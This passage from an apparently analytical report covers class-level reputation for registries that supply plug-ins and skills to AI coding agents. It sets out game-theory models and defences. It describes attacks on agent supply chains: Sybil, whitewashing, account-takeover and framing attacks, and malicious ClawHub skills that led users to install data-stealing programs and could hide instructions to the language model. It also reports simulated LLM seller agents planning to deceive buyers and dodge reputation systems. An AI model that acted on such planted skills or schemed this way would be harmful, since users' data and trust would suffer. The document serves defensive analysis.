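The strategies that evolve are often too pessimistic. Even where most encounters are cooperative, players tend to help a group less than its past conduct would justify. If remembering individuals takes more effort, players know fewer people personally and sort the rest into broader groups, which makes cooperation harder. If the groups stay the same, a sudden fall in the benefit of cooperation, from five times its cost to 2.5 times, can turn positive stereotypes negative even if the members are by nature as trustworthy as before.

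#### When a group reputation helps

*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) compares individual and group reputations. It finds that group reputations can produce more or less cooperation than individual ones, depending on how widely people share reputations. According to Penn Today, a donor in the model forms a stereotype by observing one random member of a group and applying the result to everyone in it.

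Judging a member by its group gives a very crude estimate and weakens the link between conduct and reward. A member that refuses to help can still benefit from the group's good reputation, and a helpful member may suffer because the donor happened to observe another member.

Group reputations can nevertheless increase cooperation if people share them more widely than individual ones. A likely reason is that they prevent misunderstandings. Suppose A refuses to help B because A thinks B is a cheat. If C thinks B is honest, C will think badly of A and may refuse to help A. If everyone instead judges B by the same opinion of B's group, C will see A's refusal as justified. A shared opinion may therefore do less damage than conflicting ones, even if it is less accurate.

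When people in the model can change how much they stereotype, Kawakatsu and colleagues find that stereotyping can spread and be hard to displace, even though it reduces cooperation and lets defectors invade. One plausible reason is that a person who checks individual records does the work alone, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that checking encourages. Receivers then have a free-rider problem much like the publishers'. The coding agent, for example, would gain little by being the only receiver that looked up each publisher's record, because publishers wouldn't change their conduct for one customer.

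#### Impressions of a strategy

In these three models, people belong to groups with fixed labels. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases stereotypes on strategies, or ways of behaving. A strategy's standing is the long-run share of its users who have a good reputation, so the reputations those users earn determine the stereotype.

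Wei and colleagues count the stable combinations of a strategy and a rule for judging others that produce some cooperation. Stereotyping here means that donors with a new strategy use the established strategy's standing in place of the recipient's own reputation. There are 25 such combinations without stereotyping, 44 when these donors stereotype 20% of the time, and 60 when they always do. Eight of the added combinations are almost as cooperative as the best ones without stereotyping, and all of the original 25 remain stable.

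In this model, only rare newcomers with a different strategy stereotype anyone. The established population continues to judge individuals, so this result is not clear evidence in favour of judging by class. If most people have good reputations, a stereotyping newcomer mistakes some bad recipients for good ones and loses some of its own payoff by helping them. This can put the newcomer at a disadvantage, making the established strategy harder to replace.

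The added combinations also do no better than before against people who never help, because those people ignore all reputations. The combinations were unstable before only because another cooperative strategy could replace them. More kinds of cooperation are therefore stable, but this doesn't show that a population in which everybody stereotypes would cooperate more.

#### Why the results differ

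The table compares the assumptions that matter most.

| Model | Who judges by group | Who still tracks individuals | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masuda | Everyone, when dealing with outsiders | Members of the same group | Full or limited to the group, depending on how members judge each other |
| Stewart and Raihani | Everyone, outside their own circle | Members of the same social circle | Falls as groups get larger |
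| Kawakatsu and colleagues | Donors who stereotype | Donors who don't stereotype | Rises or falls, depending on how widely people share reputations |
| Wei and colleagues | Rare newcomers with a different strategy | The established population | More stable forms of cooperation |

Cooperation is most secure when someone who knows what an individual did can reward or punish them for it. In Masuda's model the member's own group can do this, and in the model by Wei and colleagues almost everyone does. In Stewart and Raihani's model, nobody rewards or punishes a member individually for how it treats outsiders, so group size determines whether members cooperate.

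The effect of sharing information also depends on the rest of the model. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that widely shared stereotypes can help, whereas Stewart and Raihani report that stereotypes become less positive when players use everyone's experience instead of their own. In the first model, sharing aligns people's judgements of whether a refusal was fair. In the second, players don't judge whether refusals are fair, and pooling probably weakens each player's response to how others have treated them. The second model seems closer to a plug-in registry, where a receiver cares whether the software works, not whether the publisher was right to refuse somebody else.

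All four results come from mathematics and simulations. They show what to look for in a real group, but not how large the effects would be.

### What groups can do

A group that wants to keep its good name can choose its members, monitor them, expel offenders and make them compensate the others.

Careful selection of members can remove the corrupt steady state. In the earlier example based on Tirole's model, receivers would trust clean records even if every opportunist cheated, provided that at least 69% of the registry's publishers were honest by nature. A clean record would then be worth protecting, and the opportunists would stop cheating. But an entrance test may not distinguish opportunists from honest publishers, because opportunists behave well while they are trying to get in, and publishers that join in order to cheat will also prepare for the test.

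A registry needs much better inspections to regain trust after a scandal than to prevent cheating in the first place. In the same example, a 47% chance of discovering past cheating is enough to keep opportunists honest while receivers trust the registry. Once the registry is in the corrupt state, receivers will trust clean records again only if the chance is about 93%, because they need to be confident that a clean record isn't just undiscovered cheating.

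Members have little reason to police one another. In the registry of 500, a publisher that spends a day exposing a careless rival prevents a $1,000 loss but receives only $2 of the benefit. In Masuda's model, members do monitor how others in their group treat outsiders, but the model assumes they get this information without effort or expense. A large registry will usually need to hire staff and charge a membership fee to pay them.

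The threat of expulsion deters poor work more when membership is worth more. Tirole applies his model to a firm whose customers know its average quality but not which worker made their product. The firm dismisses any worker it catches doing poor work. Suppose good work costs a member $4 a month in effort, the group has a 50% chance each month of finding out if a member has ever done poor work, and members value a dollar next month at 85 cents today. The threat of expulsion then keeps opportunists working well if membership is worth more than about $5.40 a month. They therefore work well in a respected group where membership is worth $10 a month, but not in a disreputable group where it is worth $3, so the disreputable group stays disreputable.

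Tirole argues that dismissing only proven offenders won't restore a group's lost reputation. A firm's only chance is to replace everyone, including the honest workers it can't identify, and it can do this only if it can bear the cost. Similarly, a registry could close and readmit publishers under stricter rules. That would be hard on its honest members, though perhaps no worse than staying in a registry that no receiver trusts.

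Compensation shifts the shared cost back to the member that caused it. If a careless publisher in the registry of 500 has to pay the other members the $998 they lose, it bears the full $1,000 and will spend the $50 on testing. The money would also help the innocent members, who can lose a great deal, as uncontaminated Chinese dairies did after the melamine scandal. But collecting it may require a deposit, which careful publishers could also lose over an honest bug.

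Part-ownership of one another's businesses has a similar effect without requiring anyone to prove fault. In one version of Baland and Ferroni's model, each firm holds a share of its competitors' profits. A careless member with a 10% share in each of the other 499 publishers would bear about $102 of the $1,000 loss, enough to make testing worthwhile. A cartel that only coordinates how much its members sell doesn't improve their conduct, because buyers still can't see which member behaved well.

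Honest members could also leave and form a smaller group. In a registry of five, the $200 share of the loss is enough by itself to make everyone test. But a receiver would have only five publishers' records to judge a newcomer by. If none of the known publishers is bad, the earlier formula gives the newcomer's first plug-in an estimated 0.886 chance of being sound, below the 0.917 the receiver needs to admit it even with an inspection. For a registry of 500, the estimate would be 0.998.

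The large registry can get most of the small one's advantage by publishing each member's own results. Established publishers then have individual reputations to protect, and receivers can still use all 500 records to judge a newcomer.

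## How class-level trust is exploited, and the defences

A good class record gets an unknown publisher's first plug-in accepted, so it is valuable to anyone who wants to do harm. An attacker can exploit a record that honest members built, and those members bear much of the damage when receivers discover the attack.

| Attack | Effect on the class record | What the receiver sees | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
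| Joining in order to cheat | Hardly moves | A genuine newcomer with a valid credential | An entry cost higher than what a newcomer can steal |
| Returning under a new name (whitewashing) | Newcomers' record gets worse | One more newcomer | Poor terms for newcomers, entry fees, or one identity per person |
| Taking over a member | No change until the harmful release | An established publisher with a long record | Checks on each release and on changes of control |
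| Filling the class with controlled identities (a Sybil attack) | Rises | Many members with spotless records | Counting only records that are expensive to fake |
| Misbehaving inside a rival class (framing) | Falls | Failures by genuine members | Finding the cause of each failure |

### Joining in order to cheat

Suppose it costs $250 to join the registry, and an attacker earns $100 from each harmful plug-in that a receiver installs. The attacker joins as a real member, so its credential is valid and receivers give it the same class estimate as anyone else who joined that month.

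If the coding agent lets a newcomer supply 20 plug-ins before their results are known, an attack that costs $250 to join can bring in up to $2,000, a profit of $1,750. With a probation limit of two, it brings in at most $200, so the attacker loses at least $50 even if nobody ever catches it. The defence works without detecting the attack within the limit, as long as the limit multiplied by the gain from one harmful plug-in is less than the cost of joining.

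That works if there is only one receiver. A second receiver with its own limit of two raises the attacker's earnings to $400, which makes the attack profitable again. With ten receivers, the attacker can place 20 plug-ins and earn $2,000, as much as it could from one careless receiver, even though each of the ten followed a rule that looked safe.

The registry could raise its fee, but if 100 receivers each set their own limit of two installations, joining would have to cost more than $20,000, which few honest publishers could pay. A joint limit is better, because a $250 fee is enough again if the registry allows each newcomer only two installations in total until the results are in. The drawback is that 98 of the 100 receivers have to wait while the other two take the risk.

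An attacker can also behave well until the limit ends. Suppose that takes five sound plug-ins, which cost $50 each to make. Six harmful plug-ins would then bring in more than the attacker spent. It is safer to raise the limit in steps, so that a publisher can never steal more than it stands to lose.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 on research by Zenity Labs into skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Some attackers had cloned skills and waited before adding code that steals credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

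### The ClawHub skills

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that steals data.

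Users probably knew nothing about the publishers. They could see a listing in the project's marketplace, professional-looking documentation, and names that suggested familiar services such as YouTube or Google Workspace. The listing was weak evidence, because anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account had published more than 300 skills. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, found malware in all of them. A limit of two skills per new account would have forced the operator to run more than 150 accounts, but it would not have made the attack unprofitable, because accounts cost almost nothing.

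The case also complicates the earlier advice to count publishers rather than artifacts, because the receiver should count whatever it is choosing between. Counting publishers is right for judging a new publisher, but it makes ClawHub look safer than counting skills does, since an account with 300 malicious skills is only one bad publisher. A user who searches the marketplace for a YouTube tool is choosing between skills, and an attacker who floods the results raises the chance that the user picks a malicious one.

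OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill at publication and again each day. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the marketplace automatically approves skills that the scan rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. The maintainers cautioned that the scan could miss cleverly hidden instructions to the language model. Scanning reduces what an attacker can expect to earn from each attempt, but trying again still takes almost no money or effort.

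### Returning under a new name

An expelled publisher can leave its failures behind by applying again under another name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how the ability to change names affects cooperation in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of new players joins. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

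If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. As long as no more than half the players leave each round, nobody gains by breaking the rule, and everyone gets 1. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can take 2 from a trusting partner, change its name, and find another trusting partner in the next round.

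In theory, the threat of collective punishment deters selfish players from defecting. Everyone cooperates until the first defection, after which nobody ever cooperates again. But a single malicious player or an accidental keystroke is enough to cause that collapse.

The more robust solution is to make newcomers put up with bad treatment. For example, established players might defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose a tenth of the players are new in each round. A newcomer's first round is then worth −0.8 on average, and each later round is worth 1.1. An established player that cheats another one gains 1, but if it returns under a new name, it gets −0.8 in the next round instead of 1.1. Even allowing for the 10% chance that it would have left by then, its expected loss is larger than its gain.

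The average payoff in this example is 0.91, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with a small but persistent share of malicious players or mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than the dues equilibrium. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can change names freely.

Honest newcomers bear most of that burden, because if the dues work, hardly anyone changes names to escape a bad record, and nearly everyone subject to the dues really is new.

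This is a problem for Teacy and colleagues' suggestion that receivers trust new names according to how newcomers have behaved so far. Strict terms keep whitewashers away, which improves the newcomers' record. If receivers then relax the terms, whitewashing becomes worthwhile again. A receiver therefore can't assume that newcomers would behave as well under looser terms as they did under strict ones.

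#### Fees and single identities

An entry fee lets receivers trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat has to pay again for each new name. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee at least goes to somebody, whereas a deliberately slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee also keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" also proposes a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person exactly one identifier for each community, and encryption keeps it separate from the person's real name. A member who misbehaves can't come back under a new identifier, so the community can cooperate as fully as under real names. If several registries counted as one community, expulsion from one could mean exclusion from all.

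For software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or company operating the agent, because one operator can create any number of agents. The issuer would also need a way to stop operators from buying other people's identifiers.

### When a good name is worth more spent than kept

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the stakes of each encounter don't depend on how good a player's name is. A publisher with a good name gets more business, so it has more to lose by cheating and also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. An agent's reputation consists of its score and the depth of the record behind it, and the two together determine how much business it gets. In each period the agent compares

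honest value = f·v − c + β·V(next)

cheating value = (θ − s)·v − R + β·V(restart)

Here v is the value of the business it handles, f is the fee it earns on that business, and c is the cost of effort and of keeping a stake locked up. If it cheats, it takes a share θ, loses a stake s and pays a cost R to restart. V is the value of future income, either under the current name or after the restart, and β is how much a unit of income next period is worth today.

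Their baseline settings are easier to follow in dollars. Suppose an agent earns 6% of the business it handles each month and could steal 70% of it. Restarting costs $50, and a new agent handles only $10 of business a month. The agent values a dollar next month at 90 cents. Suppose also that reputations change too slowly to matter, as Gatta and colleagues assume in part of their analysis. The table shows the total dollar value of each choice.

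| Monthly business | Stay honest | Cheat once and restart |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 180 | 165 |
| $1,000 | 600 | 655 |
| $1,000, with a $100 stake | 570 | 555 |

Without a stake, cheating becomes worthwhile at about $446 of business a month, so in this example the more successful agents cheat. But if the agent valued next month's dollar at 95 cents, its $60 monthly fee would be worth $1,200 in total, and it would stay honest.

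The cost of restarting matters just as much. If restarting were free, agents of every size would cheat, but if it cost a little over $105, even the agent with $1,000 of business would stay honest.

#### How class-level trust makes restarting easier

Gatta and colleagues' comparison also applies to a newcomer trusted on its class's good record, although they don't model classes. Suppose membership of a trusted registry brings a new agent $200 of business a month instead of $10. The agent could steal $140, pay $50 to restart and repeat this each month, for a profit of $90 each time. Honest work would earn it $12. Restarting would have to cost at least $128 to prevent this.

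The better the terms newcomers get because of their class's record, the more the registry has to charge for a new membership or the more tightly receivers have to limit what newcomers handle. A receiver that improves its terms because the class has done well should check that the membership charge is still high enough.

#### The cost of stakes

The stake in the table deters cheating because a cheating agent forfeits $100. Keeping that money locked up costs the agent 3% a month, or $3, which reduces the value of honest work by $30. Gatta and colleagues find that when cheating is so unattractive that agents always stay honest, a larger stake never raises the effort agents put into quality and can lower it. This is because extra business is worth less to an agent that has to lock up money to get it.

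If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. Under the paper's assumptions, this increase never makes an honest agent start cheating, at least when reputations barely change. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest that paying a return on it would reduce the burden.

They also compare an agent that has to restart after cheating with one that keeps its name and gets a bad score. In their numerical results, cheating generally benefits the agent in fewer situations when it is forced to restart, because it loses its long record as well as its score. Expulsion should therefore deter cheating more than a bad rating does. All of this comes from a theoretical model that they have not yet tested on real markets.

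### Simulated sellers with an exit plan

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would think of such strategies. It ran five simulations of a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running the older model GPT-4o. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Sellers could advertise either kind as the other, so selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could leave a good or bad rating.

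Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller showed an intention to cheat near the end, when its rating would no longer matter. On average, 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 43% to exploit the early rounds, before ratings appeared. Only 23% planned to build a good rating on cheap products and then cheat on expensive ones.

The sellers' actions were milder than their plans. About 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were low-quality products sold as high-quality. The prompt made maximising profit the sellers' sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality, so the result is weak evidence about agents with other instructions. The questions may also have suggested some of the plans.

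In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that a buyer could claim for a $1 fee if the product was not as advertised. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3%. Sellers' average total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains almost doubled. Warrants did less in a simulated price war, where there were 8.0 misrepresented sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without.

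This is a reasonable demonstration that deposits work when a buyer can easily prove fault. It isn't a fair test of reputation, because buyers had more money than they could spend and bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller concerned only with profit would have cheated in every round of the market without warrants, so profit alone doesn't explain why these sellers were honest so often.

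### Taking over a member

An attacker can skip the newcomer stage by stealing an established publisher's key or buying its account. The coding agent then attributes the attacker's release to that publisher. In the earlier example, a publisher with 100 sound plug-ins has an estimate of 0.993, above the 0.980 at which the coding agent installs plug-ins unchecked. The agent therefore installs the attacker's plug-in without inspecting it, although it would have inspected one from an honest newcomer.

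Entry costs and probation limits don't stop an attacker who acquires an established account, because its real owner has already paid the costs and passed probation. The attacker compares what it can steal with the price of the account. If 1,000 receivers automatically install a publisher's updates and each harmful installation earns the attacker $100, the publisher's account is worth up to $100,000 to the attacker.

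Signed build provenance, delays and restricted permissions can still help, because none of them relies on the publisher's record.

When a publisher openly changes owners, the receiver can give its old results less weight, as described earlier. Private sales are harder to deal with. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, so a good name is weaker evidence of its holder's skill. In another of his models, owners have a reason to behave well until the sale because they can sell their names. A registry that banned all sales might therefore remove one of the few incentives a departing publisher has to stay honest.

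### Filling a class with controlled identities

An attacker can also improve the class record and then exploit the trust this creates. In the mixed registry, with one bad publisher among twenty, the estimate for a newcomer was 0.927. If the attacker adds 60 publishers with apparently clean records, the expected share of bad publishers falls from 2/22 to 2/82, and the estimate rises to 0.9805. That is just enough for the coding agent to install a newcomer's plug-in without inspecting it.

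At $250 per membership, the 60 identities cost $15,000. If membership is free, the main expense is giving them good records. Earning those records through real work for real customers is expensive, and the work is useful. The attacker can spend much less by creating fake customers that buy from its fake publishers and report that all went well. These reports can mislead a receiver that pools reports with others, but not one that relies only on its own results.

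#### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating based on payments that makes it expensive to fake customers. The rating starts with the providers a buyer already pays, and is based on where else those providers' other customers spend money.

Suppose the coding agent has paid publisher P $100, and another buyer has paid P $40 and publisher N $60. In the simplest version, this chain of payments gives N a score of $40, the smallest of the three amounts. An attacker that owns N can create a fake buyer and have it pay N any amount at almost no cost, because the attacker keeps the money. But the fake buyer must also pay P, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers can't get a score above m, however many identities it creates.

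The researchers tested this on payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. The data cover about 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. For 813 buyers that later started using a new provider, they checked whether each method had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated what it would cost an attacker to rank its own provider first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

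| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by buyers who share a provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as counting the buyers who share a provider, and manipulating it to reach first place costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on what the attacker could gain. Reaching first place for the largest buyer costs only $291, which is less than the coding agent could lose to one stolen password. The test also measured which providers buyers chose next, not whether those providers were good.

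Anduin doesn't solve the newcomer problem. A buyer sees no rating for a new provider until someone who shares another provider with that buyer has paid the new one, and the tests left out providers with fewer than two buyers. A buyer with no payment history can't use the ratings. The security proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover takeovers of those providers.

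A class record could fill part of this gap. The coding agent could use it to admit an unrated publisher under a tight limit, then switch to payment-based ratings once other buyers have paid. An attacker could then exploit the class record only during the short period when the limit keeps the possible damage lowest.

### Misbehaving inside a rival class

In a framing attack, the attacker wants receivers to notice the failure. For example, a competing registry could pay $250 to put a publisher in this one and have it deliberately supply a bad plug-in. The coding agent would see a member of this registry actually fail.

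In the mixed registry, one more bad publisher lowers the estimate for newcomers from 0.927 to 0.896. The coding agent needs an estimate of at least 0.917 to admit a newcomer, even with an inspection, so it would start refusing all of them. The attack doesn't have to bring in money itself, as long as the business that moves to the competitor is worth more than $250.

Large classes are harder to frame. If the coding agent had records of 500 publishers, 25 of them bad, the competitor would need 30 more bad ones to push the estimate below 0.917, at a cost of $7,500. Members of a small registry have more reason to behave well, as the previous section found, but a small registry is also much cheaper to discredit.

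The attacker can do more damage by making a failure look like a shared fault. In the earlier example with a common build tool, failures by two publishers cut the estimate for everyone else's plug-ins from 0.955 to 0.678. The receiver's rule is sensible when failures are accidental, but it lets an attacker cast suspicion on everyone who uses the tool for $500, the price of two memberships.

The best defence is to find out what went wrong by rebuilding the same source code with another tool. If the original tool is flawed, this should remove the fault. If the fault remains, the publisher put it in the source, by accident or on purpose, and other members' plug-ins are no more suspect than before. This takes work, but the registry has good reason to do it and publish the result.

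The receiver can also keep separate records for new and established members. A framer that has just joined then lowers the estimate for newcomers but has little effect on the estimate for established members. Honest newcomers still lose trust, but if the receiver occasionally gives newcomers low-risk trials, a single planted failure won't shut them out permanently.

Where anyone can post a rating, as in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, a competitor can damage a group's reputation without joining it. Requiring proof of payment makes it harder to invent bad experiences, but a determined competitor can still buy one plug-in from each member and complain about every purchase.

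## How language-model agents treat strangers from a group

The receivers in the earlier models follow chosen formulas. The coding agent runs on a language model, and no formula sets how much weight it gives a registry's name or a publisher's own results. A careful receiver would ignore a label that comes with no evidence, use what it has seen members of the class do, and rely more on a member's own record as that record grows. Two experiments from September and October 2026 test parts of this behavior with points and quiz answers instead of software.

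### Sharing points with a labelled stranger

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded who gave what to whom, along with the group names. Each agent then repeatedly divided ten points between two candidates, with no memory of its other decisions. Chen varied one feature at a time, such as whether the agent could see its log or the group names, and ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

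Favouritism here means the points the candidate from the agent's own group receives minus the points the other candidate receives. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the group names but has no log. The history effect is the extra favouritism it shows when it also has its log.

In one version of the decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the other it could keep some or all of them. Chen notes that every earlier experiment of this kind on language models seems to have used the first version.

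| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

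When the agent could not keep any points, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. Across those 12, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agent could keep points. The history effect was about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models when the agent could keep points. It was usually much smaller when the agent could not, partly because agents already gave most of the points to their own group based on the label alone, so history could add little.

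Much of the label effect comes from how the experimenter poses the question. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling GPT-4.1-mini that it would receive nothing, the share of ten-to-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points eliminated those splits. A coding agent that strongly prefers one registry in a hypothetical question might give the name much less weight when it would lose something by choosing a bad plug-in. Still, most of these models gave some weight to a meaningless label, which a careful receiver would ignore.

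The history effect extended to strangers, a simple case of class-level trust. Chen introduced two new agents, one with each label, and the log included a note that neither had interacted with anyone yet. On 13 of the 15 models, agents with a history favoured the stranger with their own group's label. On GPT-4.1-mini, the history increased this preference by about 3.5 points.

Favouritism also depends on the group label. When Chen hid the group names and gave familiar candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. The agents could not check labels, so an impostor could have benefited from a group's history just by using its label.

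### What the agents learn from history

Chen also replaced the real logs with scripted ones. When the log showed everyone splitting points evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every OpenAI model. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen models favoured the other group too, by up to 9 points. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their group.

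A receiver that uses evidence well studies the registry's past plug-ins to predict the next one, whereas a conformist copies how others treat the registry. In one of Chen's scripts, the log contained only the agent's own past gifts, which are no evidence of how anyone else behaves. Yet 13 of the 15 models still favoured their own group, by about 4.5 to 8 points.

A coding agent with this habit might refuse a registry because it has done so before. This would make the missing-evidence trap worse, since each refusal would give the agent another reason to refuse without providing new evidence about the registry.

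GPT-6 Astra behaved differently, splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when playing live. Its even opening moves also produced an even history, so these replies don't establish that it refuses to judge agents by group. When given a scripted log in which each group favoured itself, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. The effect was 5.0 points when the log contained only other agents' gifts and 0.2 points when it contained only its own, so Astra responded to what others had done and hardly at all to its own past choices.

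Claude Sonnet 5.5 also treated the groups evenly at first, then followed a scripted norm whether the norm favoured its own group or the other. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group (3.2 points) much more than favouritism towards its own (0.8). An agent that treats groups evenly in a fresh test may behave quite differently after watching others discriminate.

### When a member's record contradicts its group's

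In another script, each group favoured its own members, but the two candidates had done the opposite. The candidate from the agent's own group had given it 0 to 2 points out of ten every time, and the outsider had given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, by margins from 1.3 points on GPT-4o to 8.9 on GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest models favoured the member of their own group, and GPT-4.1-mini did so by 4.3 points.

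Chen hid the group names in this test, so the agents had to infer each candidate's group from the log. When the names were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to favouring their own group, by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The result with visible names is more worrying for the plug-in case, where the receiver normally sees the registry's name next to the publisher's.

The test was easy, even for the models that passed. The candidates' records were consistent and pointed in opposite directions, so almost any sensible rule would have favoured the outsider. Cases with little individual evidence, such as a single bad plug-in, are difficult because the right response depends on how much members of the class differ. Chen's experiment doesn't test how quickly an agent should shift from relying on a group's reputation to relying on an individual's record.

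Reading an individual agent's record is probably not the main obstacle for larger models. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) measured how often models could identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. Most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On the harder GPQA set, two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using this information well is a separate skill. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), remembering peers changed whom agents asked for advice, but the researchers detected no improvement in the agents' answers.

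Some systems avoid the conflict by recording reputations only for individuals. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one in which agents write short assessments of each other, with scores from −1 to 1, and update them after meetings and gossip. The system sustained cooperation in three simulated settings. However, an agent that nobody has met or gossiped about has no assessment, and the system has no group reputation to use instead.

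### A cheating member and a new one

Chen also added log entries in which a member of the agent's group had cheated. Agents then gave that member nothing on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Their favouritism towards the group's other members changed by less than one point on 14 models, and on eight of these the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero by a strict test.

For members the agent already knows, this is roughly the right response to one person's misconduct. In the mixed registry, one more bad publisher mainly lowered the estimate for newcomers. Chen's figures concern agents the receiver had already dealt with, so they don't settle how a scandal affects a stranger with the same label. The cheating also had no shared cause, so the test can't show whether agents would become warier of the whole group after a fault in a shared tool.

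The result contrasts with Chen's earlier escape-room game, where Claude Opus 4.6 checked its innocent teammates more often after one teammate failed. But that game measured how much agents paid to check answers, not how generously they treated each other, and a worried agent can pay for more checks without becoming less generous.

After the scandal, the agents' written statements changed more than their treatment of other members. Agents on 12 of the 15 models reported identifying less with their group, and on 14 models nearly all of them gave up a point to disavow the cheat. Someone who asked an agent whether it still trusted the group might therefore expect more spillover than its decisions would show.

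Chen tested newcomers in a version with three groups, where agents could change group. On 11 of the 15 models, members gave an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. Chen attributes this gap to the newcomer's lack of a record rather than to hostility. This fits the results for strangers, where a shared label helped against someone with the other label but counted for little against a member with a good record.

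These splits are weak evidence of how much the agents trusted the newcomer. An agent that thinks one candidate is slightly better can reasonably give it nearly everything, so a 9-to-1 split may reflect a small difference. An admission decision also doesn't have to be a choice between candidates, since the coding agent can install plug-ins from both an established publisher and a new one if both are good enough.

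### Sensitivity to wording

Chen repeated the main comparison with four wordings of the prompt, including one in plain prose and one that replaced "group" with "team". In the costly version, the history effect varied by more than 2 points across wordings on eight of the fifteen models. With the plain-prose wording, the effect fell from 3.8 points to −0.1 on GPT-4.1-mini and nearly disappeared on GPT-4o.

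On the nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points in every wording. The label effect in the costly version stayed small on every model. These are Chen's most reliable results, though most comparisons used only four to eight groups of agents per model and condition. For the weaker models, a developer who rewrites the system prompt may unintentionally change how much an agent relies on a group's record.

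### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how labels affect decisions that have a right answer. They gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks covering line lengths, factual knowledge and logic. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, after showing it the answers of seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option.

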